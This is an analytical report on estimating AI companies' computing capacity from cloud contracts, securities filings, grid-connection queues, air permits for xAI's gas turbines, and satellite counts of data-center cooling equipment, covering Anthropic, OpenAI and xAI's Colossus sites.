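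The headline value of a cloud contract can be much larger than the amount the customer has committed to pay. SpaceX disclosed in its May 2026 share prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to paying only about $3.75 billion at any time.

Some contracts come with a capacity figure that may not match the dollar figure. *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* (龙, 2026) summarizes, in Chinese, The Information's September 2026 tally of Anthropic's known deals. Microsoft was to supply about a gigawatt for at least $30 billion. Two smaller cloud companies, Lambda and Nscale, were to supply at least 460 megawatts over six years for $80 billion, nearly six times as much money per megawatt. The 460 megawatts probably covers only part of what Anthropic is paying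 for, in which case converting it into chips would give far too few.

### Colossus 1, a data center whose owner does not use it

Under the SpaceX contract, Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, which xAI built in 2024 to train its own models, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 GB200s at the older site, or about 276,000 H100e in total. Anthropic announced that the site had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs, close to Epoch AI's figures of 340 megawatts and 230,000 GPUs.

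Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic took over the chips on June 1, 2026, because the company had said it would get access "within the month" of May. The change was not visible in satellite images from mid-June, which showed no major difference from February. Until the announcement, an analyst would reasonably have credited the chips to SpaceXAI, whose capacity Epoch AI had put at 635,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Moving 276,000 H100e to Anthropic cuts that figure by over 40 percent and raises Anthropic's 1.19 million by about 23 percent.

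The rent also shows how the spending method can mislead. At $2 per H100e-hour, $1.25 billion a month would pay for about 860,000 H100e, three times the capacity of Colossus 1. If the rent covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $6.20 per H100e-hour. The actual price depends on how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic got, which neither company has made clear.

Google's contract with SpaceX is a better guide. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs. If they are GB200s, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's payments would cover Colossus 1 and roughly 100,000 H100e at Colossus 2.

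Epoch AI suggested in May that Anthropic might be paying a large premium, and Google's price makes this more likely. Anthropic needed chips quickly, and a customer that can leave on 90 days' notice would normally pay more than one with a five-year contract.

### What the 2026 filings added

A company must file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the US public for the first time. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 and made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on October 26. Until then, outsiders had pieced together Anthropic's obligations from announcements, leaks and other companies' accounts.

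Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* tried this in July using the filings of companies that sell compute to Anthropic or own part of it. Most of the large deals appeared only in the suppliers' backlog totals, which combine all customers' signed but undelivered orders. The SpaceX prospectus, however, named Anthropic and gave the price.

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments varied widely, mainly because analysts counted different things. After the S-1 came out, Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026) reported the total from a November 2 amendment, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) covered the next amendment, filed on November 10.

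| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| inter.capital | about $145 billion | three agreements, with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and SpaceX |
| AllMind, September | over $180 billion | Anthropic's own announcements |
| The Information (via 龙), September | up to $517 billion | announced and reported deals since October 2025 |
| Parekh, October | up to $750 billion | the draft S-1, including up to $150 billion still in negotiation |
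| Mowshowitz, October | about $800 billion | the first public S-1 |
| Rubio-Licht, November | over $895 billion | all future commitments, mostly for infrastructure |
| EconoTimes, November | $900.9 billion | purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing |

Even the most complete outside tally reached less than 60 percent of the total in the November 2 amendment. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic kept signing contracts during those two months and the filed total includes some obligations unrelated to compute. Totals drawn from a single filing also depend on which lines are counted. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the same October filing that Mowshowitz summarized as roughly $800 billion.

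Parekh's breakdown of the draft also separates possible deals from signed ones. Google Cloud was to receive $111 billion, Amazon's cloud business $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion, and at least $160 billion more was for TPUs from Broadcom. The $150 billion still in negotiation was a fifth of the headline total. Some of those deals may have been signed by November, which would explain part of the rise.

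### Checking earlier estimates against the filings

The S-1 gave outsiders a reliable figure for Anthropic's spending. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In May, Epoch AI had relayed reports of about $3 billion for the first quarter and a planned $6 billion for the second, a total within 1 percent of the filed number. The match is good evidence that the leaks were accurate, but weaker evidence that outsiders' estimating methods work, because the reporters' sources had probably seen Anthropic's own figures.

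The new numbers can be used to test the 2024 estimate. If Anthropic's run rate was $3.58 billion at the start of 2025 and it spent $6.8 billion that year, then with steady growth the run rate would have reached about $11.5 billion by year-end. The reported $3 billion for the first quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $12 billion a year, so Epoch AI's starting point looks about right. This supports the estimate's dollar figure, but not its assumed price of $1.95.

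Spending in the same quarter can be used to check Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, which was based on power. Long contracts in 2025 typically cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, so $12 billion a year would pay for about 860,000 to 1.05 million H100e. Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.19 million, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The spending would match the central estimate if Anthropic paid about $1.15 per H100e-hour, which is plausible because Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips made up about half its fleet by power.

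Downing (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went to serving customers. The filing supports Epoch AI's earlier judgment that most of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending went to research and training, and it adds a figure. Anthropic's net loss is a much worse guide to its compute. Nearly all of its first-half loss of about $80 billion came from a rise in its share price, which forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into stock.

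Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, or 58 percent of its $17 billion revenue. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI compared this with the $433 million the company spent on compute in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

Converting the latest quarter's spending into chips requires two prices. Anthropic was spending roughly $40 billion a year, including $15 billion on the SpaceX contract. At Google's price of $4.50 an hour, that $15 billion pays for about 380,000 H100e. If the other $25 billion went to chips at $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, it paid for 1.8 to 2.2 million more. The total is 2.2 to 2.6 million H100e, about double the estimate for the end of 2025. It would be lower if Anthropic's other suppliers also raised their prices in 2026, or if much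 of the bill covered things other than chips.

The November 10 amendment added a schedule of payments. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The $70.7 billion is well above the current $40 billion a year, so Anthropic's capacity should keep growing quickly through most of 2027.

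How quickly is harder to determine. At $2 an hour, $70.7 billion would pay for an average of 4 million H100e over the year, compared with 6.2 million at $1.30 and 1.8 million at $4.50. Even an exact dollar figure therefore leaves the number of chips uncertain by more than a factor of three. Anthropic may also spend some of the money on buying chips outright, and a chip it pays for in 2027 can run for years afterwards.

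Some of these agreements require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, so they are better evidence of future compute than an announcement or a contract with a 90-day exit. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and that if many did, the company might have to resell chips or renegotiate.

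Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible. That same month, Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. Eleven months later, its commitments through 2030 were two and a half times that amount. If Anthropic still plans this way, it probably expects to use more compute than it has signed for.

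## Grid connections, permits and on-site power plants

Analysts who start from electricity don't need to know rental prices, because a chip draws the same power whatever it costs to rent. A large data center also needs permission from several public bodies before it can use much electricity, and analysts can often find its size in megawatts in the paperwork before the first chip arrives.

### The documents behind a planned site

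A developer usually starts by asking the local utility for a grid connection. In most of Texas these requests end up with ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid. ERCOT tracks every proposed site that would draw more than 75 megawatts (ERCOT, 2026). It often knows only the megawatts requested, the timing and a rough location, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. Outsiders see even less, because ERCOT publishes totals and keeps individual sites confidential. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that data on planned projects in the state included a power estimate for fewer than half of them.

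Companies sometimes disclose the status of their grid connections themselves. Core Scientific, a data center operator, said ERCOT had conditionally approved the 300 megawatts the company already runs at Pecos, Texas, and was still studying another 300, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*.

A utility that wants to raise rates or build a power plant has to explain to state regulators who needs the electricity, and its customers and critics can testify. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* covers an Arizona case which found that Microsoft, a customer of the utility APS, runs at nearly 100 percent of its capacity around the clock. An analyst can therefore treat Microsoft's capacity there as power in use.

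Air-quality permits are often the most useful documents. Data centers keep diesel generators for backup power, and because these pollute, the owner normally needs a permit that states the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough to power the whole site, in which case a permit for 100 generators of 3 megawatts each would suggest a site of about 300 megawatts. But Epoch AI warns that some owners install far less, increasingly at the largest AI sites, which would make the estimate too low. Gas turbines need air permits too. The applications may include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned.

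Building and water permits describe the structure and its cooling. A permit document for a Google data center in Omaha lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is enough to remove about 210 megawatts of heat by a standard industry conversion. Some developers also negotiate tax reductions with local governments, and the agreements typically describe the land, the promised investment and the construction deadlines. Epoch AI used one of these agreements to study the Goodnight data center in Texas, a project of the developer Crusoe.

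How much of this information is public varies by place. In Texas it depends partly on whether a project needs a tax break, new zoning or a special permit, according to The Texas Tribune, and developers can use nondisclosure agreements and shell companies to hide the details. The county permit for xAI's gas turbines in Memphis is in the name of CTC Property LLC, so a search for "xAI" could easily miss it. Permits also describe plans, which can change. For example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025.

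### Why connection queues overstate what developers will build

Connection requests are the worst guide to future capacity of all these documents. ERCOT's queue grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026 it held about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers. ERCOT's grid has never delivered more than 91.1 gigawatts at one time, a record set in July 2026. The queue grew more than sevenfold in about 20 months, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about threefold a year.

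According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests*, data center requests nationwide total more than 700 gigawatts, about ten times what data centers currently use, and Texas has the largest share.

One reason is that a place in the queue costs very little. In June 2026 companies still only had to fill out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. Developers could therefore ask for power before they had land, money or a customer. A company that wants one data center may file requests for several sites and build wherever it can get power first. Several developers may also each file for a site, hoping to sign the same tenant. The utility AEP Texas now requires applicants to disclose overlapping requests and prove they have financing and control of the land.

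Some of the requests are real projects that are waiting. Billo, an ERCOT vice president, told its board that some might be stuck in utilities' backlogs. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the stages the requests had reached in April 2026.

| Stage in April 2026 | Gigawatts | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has submitted no studies | 321 | 72% |
| ERCOT is reviewing the studies | 93.7 | 21% |
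| Studies meet ERCOT's requirements | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

Even sites with permission to switch on use much less power than their approvals allow. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) lists 9,042 megawatts of approvals, but the sites' individual peaks in a month added up to only 3,883 megawatts, or 43 percent. New sites take time to fill with equipment, and some large users are bitcoin mines, which often shut down when electricity is expensive. Even if every site were an AI data center, an analyst who converted the approved megawatts into running chips would get more than twice the right number.

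Texas regulators have begun to separate serious projects from the rest. Under rules they approved in June 2026, ERCOT studies large connection requests in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. Developers had to submit technical studies by July, and by about the middle of 2027 they must post financial security and prove control of their land. Enverus, an energy data company, puts the security at $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt site. That is less than 0.2% of the roughly $30 billion it costs to build and equip such a site, but too much for a developer who only hopes to find a tenant later.

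Oncor, the Dallas utility, had 293 gigawatts of data center requests in its queue at the end of September 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), but it submitted only 45 gigawatts to Batch Zero. ERCOT conditionally classified 24 of these as "base load", which keeps the capacity it already has, and 21 as "studied load", which may receive all, some or none of the capacity requested.

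Screening the projects one by one does not remove the uncertainty. Before the deadline, Enverus estimated that only 21.7 gigawatts would qualify in the whole state, less than half of what Oncor alone now has conditionally in the group. Some of Oncor's projects may still drop out, because a project that fails verification can lose its place, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). The governor ordered that check in August, and ERCOT aims to finish it by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

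Epoch AI ignores the queue totals and lists a planned data center only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of being finished. In practice this limits most of its forecasts to the next two or three years.

### From megawatts to chips

An analyst who trusts a site's power figure can convert it into chips with one formula, in which 1.14 is the allowance for computing equipment outside the AI servers:

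IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

For the PUE, Epoch AI uses a peak value of 1.2 at hyperscalers' sites, which tend to be efficient, and 1.4 elsewhere. For a hyperscaler's site with one gigawatt of facility power, the steps are

1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 = 833 MW of IT power

1,833 W × 1.14 = 2,090 W of IT power per GB200

833 MW ÷ 2,090 W ≈ 399,000 GB200 chips

399,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.01 million H100e

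The same site would hold more chips of an older type, but they would do less work.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | Chips per gigawatt of facility power | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 399,000 | 1.01 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 574,000 | 0.57 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 957,000 | 0.63 million |

An analyst who assumed H100s in a building full of GB200s would underestimate its computing capacity by more than 40 percent. When the chips are unknown, Epoch AI infers the likely type from what the owner was buying about one quarter earlier.

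The overheads matter less. Raising the PUE from 1.2 to 1.4 would cut the gigawatt site's capacity from 399,000 GB200s to 342,000. At a PUE of 1.2, varying the 14 percent allowance across Epoch AI's range of zero to 35 percent gives between 337,000 and 455,000 chips.

The name GB200 can cause a larger error. Strictly, it refers to a module with two GPUs, but the power and speed figures above are for one GPU, and people in the industry usually mean single GPUs when they count "GB200s". An analyst who mistook a count of GPUs for a count of modules would double the estimate of the site's capacity.

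OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, offers a test of the formula. From six estimates of each building's facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, Epoch AI settled on 147. At a PUE of 1.4, that is enough for about 50,000 GB200s per building. The whole site is planned to use up to 1,200 megawatts from the grid, on-site gas and batteries, enough for about 410,000 GB200s, which is close to the 400,000 that Oracle reportedly ordered. The engineers presumably sized the power supply for that order, so the match is good evidence that the formula's overheads are about right, though it doesn't show how many of the chips were running.

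The formula also shows that the Texas queue is unrealistic. If developers used data centers' share of the 474 gigawatts to run GB200s, they would need about 430 million H100e, more than eight times the roughly 50 million that the whole world is likely to have by the end of 2026.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI has disclosed its total computing capacity in gigawatts: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. If the last figure is IT power, it would run 2.3 million H100 equivalents using only GB200 chips, or 1.3 million using only H100s.

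The real fleet is a mixture, because OpenAI rents on long contracts and keeps its older chips as it adds new ones. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, after allowing for the deployment lag. By the end of 2025 this gives about 1.48 chips of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for every Blackwell chip such as the GB200. Those 2.48 chips draw

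1.48 × 1,453 W + 2,090 W ≈ 4,240 W

and provide 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model also includes the still older A100 and varies each uncertain input, and its central estimate is 1.74 million. Uncertainty about the lag alone could move the result by about 16 percent either way, since a longer lag means fewer Blackwells in the mix.

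Epoch AI's other estimate, based on reported cloud spending, is 1.64 million, only 6 percent lower. Because the two methods use different inputs, their agreement is evidence that neither is badly wrong. A wrong guess about OpenAI's mix of chips would distort the power estimate much more than the spending estimate, and a wrong rental price would distort only the spending estimate.

The spending method is weaker evidence that the figure is accurate to within 6 percent. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, which with steady growth implies a run rate of about $24 billion at the end of 2025. To get 1.64 million H100e from that, OpenAI must have paid about $1.70 per H100e-hour. The same spending would rent 2.1 million H100e at $1.30 and 1.4 million at $2.00. Both prices are plausible, so the spending method only shows that OpenAI had between 1.4 and 2.1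 million H100e.

The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from power was 384,000 H100e and the estimate from spending was 506,000. A different mix of chips cannot explain most of the gap, because 0.6 gigawatts would have run only 413,000 chips even if all of them had been H100s. OpenAI may have paid more per chip than Epoch AI assumed, or the bill may have covered other services. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, and a gap of 30 percent is probably more typical of these methods than one of 6 percent.

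OpenAI did not say whether its gigawatts measure IT power or facility power. Epoch AI estimates a 90 percent chance that they measure IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote power that way. If the 1.9 gigawatts were facility power, dividing the 1.8 million by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7 would give 1.06 to 1.63 million.

Epoch AI's second reason for choosing IT power is that the other reading gives a "surprisingly low" figure of just over 1 million. If that figure is surprising partly because of OpenAI's spending, the cross-check against spending is a little less independent than it looks, since the same evidence influenced the choice of power estimate. The spending evidence also can't settle which reading is right, because at a PUE of 1.2 the facility reading would give 1.5 million H100e, well within the spending method's range of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

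Epoch AI takes its power figure for Anthropic from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 52 percent of this powered Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest powered Nvidia and Google chips, at about 977. The weighted average is 861 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying that by Epoch AI's central power figure of 1,380 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

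There is little sign that OpenAI's memo understated Anthropic's size, though OpenAI had a reason to do so. The memo put Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, while Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

### On-site power and the xAI turbines

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity at the data center, usually from natural gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned on-site gas capacity for data centers, though many of those plans may be as speculative as the connection requests. Enverus found 23 Texas projects, totaling about 12 gigawatts, that had bypassed ERCOT's queue this way.

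On-site gas will also supply about 2.5 gigawatts, or roughly a quarter, of the capacity that Better Data Center Project could trace to particular Anthropic sites. An analyst using only grid records could miss most of that. ERCOT now offers developers with their own power plants an easier way to connect to the grid, so more of these sites may eventually appear in its records.

xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, shows how far grid records can lag behind the chips. In January 2025 the site already had 100,000 GPUs. That month the head of the Memphis utility told the city council that it was still arranging to build a substation to supply the first 150 megawatts xAI had requested. A request for another 150 was under review. Mathews (2025), in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty*, also reported that xAI had announced an expansion to a million GPUs without giving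 the utility any formal details.

By the formula above, 100,000 H100s need about 145 megawatts of IT power, or about 200 megawatts for the whole site at a PUE of 1.4. At Colossus 1, xAI used gas turbines to supply power that the grid could not yet provide. In a July 2026 letter to Elon Musk, House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) said the site had at least 16 turbines by June 2024, with 105 megawatts of capacity, and eventually 35. The county health department said that the turbines were exempt from permits. xAI applied for a permit for 15 of them in January 2025 and got it in July. An analyst who waited for the permit would have learned of the turbines more than a year after the first ones arrived, and would have counted fewer than half of them.

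xAI did the same on a larger scale for Colossus 2, placing its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In August 2025 its consultant told the state's environmental regulator that xAI planned to have 16 temporary turbines. By the end of the month there were 18. The number rose to at least 27 by early January 2026, 57 by May and 60 by June, all without air permits, according to the committee Democrats. xAI did obtain a permit in Mississippi, but it covers 41 other turbines for a permanent power plant. The best count of the temporary ones came from exhibits in a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, filed against the company in April 2026.

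xAI put the temporary turbines' total capacity at 1,445 megawatts or more. At a PUE of 1.4, that would power about 490,000 GB200s, or 1.25 million H100e. This is best read as an upper limit on what the turbines were running, because a site that makes its own power needs spare machines for repairs and may install them before the chips arrive. Outsiders disagree about how large Colossus 2 really was at any given date, and images of its cooling equipment are better evidence on that point.

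xAI argued that turbines on trailers are "mobile sources" of pollution, like vehicles, and can run for up to a year without a permit. The committee Democrats call this a misreading of the Clean Air Act, and they cite a January 2026 rule in which the Environmental Protection Agency treated portable turbines as stationary. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June, arguing that the lawsuit threatened AI innovation and military operations.

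On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court also upheld the NAACP's right to sue. The judge has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

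Musk recently spent about $1 billion on a company that owns one of the world's largest fleets of mobile gas turbines, so xAI may well use them at other sites. If the judge's reading stands, companies in Mississippi will need permits before they start such turbines, and outsiders can see the planned capacity in advance. Under xAI's reading, a data center could run for up to a year on power that appears in neither the grid queue nor the permit files.

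## Satellite and drone images of data centers

Analysts estimate how much power a data center can use by counting its cooling equipment in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so even a site without a grid connection or a permit needs cooling, and at large AI sites most of the cooling equipment stands outdoors. Analysts also compare images from different months to work out when each building started up.

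### Finding and recognizing a site

An analyst usually needs a written clue to know where to look for a data center in satellite images. Epoch AI begins with company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other databases, and it sometimes gets the exact address from a permit. When it knows only the county, its researchers search the area by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county, found a large patch of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by luck, such as new Amazon and Microsoft sites they noticed while looking for Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

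From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, and Epoch AI uses three features to tell them apart. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. Backup generators are boxes in a row along the building. A substation, where power arrives from the grid, is usually a gray slab with metal boxes and cables on it, though in China it often has its own building. A substation next to a data center may also serve other customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

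Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images about every three days. The pixels are ten meters wide, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. But to count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need pixels of 30 centimeters or less. The Federation puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so analysts buy few of them. Epoch AI lists five each for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's largest data center.

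### Dating the start of each building

Images show when a building goes up, but not when its chips start running. By default, Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to install the racks and connect the network. It assumes a later start if cooling or power equipment is missing.

Epoch AI had better evidence at Abilene. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes an image from September 26, 2025, in which Building 1 had all its equipment and many neatly parked cars, while trucks and construction machinery surrounded Building 2. Four days later the developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase, which includes both buildings, was live. Epoch AI counted only Building 1 as live. It dated Building 2 to December 24, the expected completion date in a state filing, and an image from mid-January was consistent with that.

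Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished on March 24, 2026, but fewer cars were parked beside them. On April 22 Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 megawatts were operational in Abilene, the amount two buildings use. Epoch AI therefore estimated May 23 as the start date for Buildings 3 and 4. Building 4 had its roof in September 2025, so the 150-day rule would have given a date in late February or March, at least two months too early.

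Epoch AI's estimate that the last two buildings would start operating on November 1 is less well supported. Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025, so Epoch AI added seven months, based on an April start for Building 3. But its own timeline has Building 3 starting in late May, which would move Building 8 to late November.

Drones with thermal cameras can help with this problem. SynMax (2026), a company that sells energy data, flew one over Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in August. Microsoft had announced in June that the first facility was fully operational, but an industry database listed its halls as under construction. Thermal satellites are improving too. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can take heat images with 3.5-meter pixels, sharp enough to show large buildings.

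### From fans to megawatts

To turn a count of cooling units into power, Epoch AI uses the formula

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The model estimates a cooling unit's capacity from features visible in an image, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. The relationship between these features and capacity comes from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Different types of equipment need different versions of the model. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few very large fans, while an air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine with many small ones. The chillers at Abilene have 24 fans each.

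The cooling system removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers, and the cooling overhead accounts for this extra heat. Cooling capacity therefore falls between IT power and facility power, so the overhead is between 1 and the site's peak PUE.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. The permitted water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute provides a check. By industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted capacity is

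144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, which confirms the cooling capacity, but IT power also depends on the overhead. At Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, the building's IT power could be between 175 and 210 megawatts.

The Omaha estimate was unusually good. Cooling equipment can run at different speeds, and outsiders can't see which speed the owner chose, so based on product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. The errors found so far have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI could learn the true cooling capacity, the model's estimate was nearly perfect. Where Epoch AI had some other reference, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value.

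Those percentages probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference data. A better guide for a new site is Epoch AI's estimate that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it puts a site at 500 megawatts, the true figure is probably between about 360 and 700. The Federation reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with an announced capacity of 300.

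### Six estimates for one building in Abilene

Epoch AI trusts a figure more when several kinds of evidence agree. For the facility power of each Abilene building, it had six estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others came from counting cooling units or chips. It chose 147 megawatts, well below the middle of the range, as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

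The number of chips supports this choice, since the roughly 50,000 GB200s in each building would need almost exactly 147 megawatts. Epoch AI can seldom get a chip count, but considers it more reliable than a count of cooling units.

In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts". That is 103 megawatts of IT power per building, the same figure that Crusoe had reported earlier. Dividing 147 megawatts by a PUE of 1.4 gives 105, close to Oracle's figure, while dividing 190 megawatts gives 136, about a third too high. Oracle may have repeated the buildings' design figure, so its statement is good evidence of how much power they can use but weaker evidence of how much they were using at the time.

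### The dispute over Colossus 2

xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for Colossus 2 in March 2025. By August 22, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter post, counted 119 air-cooled chillers there and put their capacity at roughly 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 121 chillers in an image from September 8 and gives the same capacity.

In mid-January 2026 Elon Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and was the "first Gigawatt training cluster in the world", with an upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts due in April. Within days, Tom's Hardware reported Epoch AI's estimate that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power even in winter. At 2,090 watts each, that many chips would need about 1,150 megawatts. Based on product specifications, the cooling units could have had at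 most twice the estimated capacity, which would still be well short of a gigawatt.

Epoch AI forecast that the site would reach a gigawatt in May, based on how fast xAI was adding cooling. Its later estimates follow, with facility power calculated at a PUE of 1.4.

| Date | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 686 MW |
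| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |

The forecast held if a gigawatt means facility power, as Epoch AI defines it. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of facility power between April 6 and June 15, though the images don't show whether it did so in May. Its IT power was just under a gigawatt in mid-June. Musk's announcement was therefore about four months early, and the site still had not reached 1.5 gigawatts of facility power by June.

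The June figure depends partly on the company's own numbers. SpaceX's share prospectus described a first cluster of 110,000 GB200s, a second of 110,000 GB300s (a later Blackwell chip), and a planned expansion of at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI assumed the prospectus's power figures covered only servers and multiplied them by 1.14 to get IT power. It then used images to check whether the expansion had happened. The cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900, so an estimate from the images alone would also be above a gigawatt of facility power.

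Two other sources are consistent with this. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted about 59 turbines in satellite images from mid-May, with about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. SpaceX's quarterly report gave its total computing capacity as 1.4 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 and 2 add up to 1.286 gigawatts, about 8 percent less. If the 1.4 gigawatts were facility power, Colossus 2 would have been slightly under a gigawatt, but that reading is less likely because the prospectus quoted server power.

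Epoch AI's latest figure for the site, in its data center hub, is 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100e.

### Earlier forecasts

The May forecast was Epoch AI's second for Colossus 2. When Epoch AI launched its data center database in November 2025, it predicted when five sites would reach a gigawatt of facility power, including Colossus 2 in February 2026. The table compares those predictions with Epoch AI's later estimates. The facility power figures assume a PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Abilene, they assume 147 megawatts per building.

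| Site | Predicted date for 1 GW | Later estimates of facility power |
|---|---|---|
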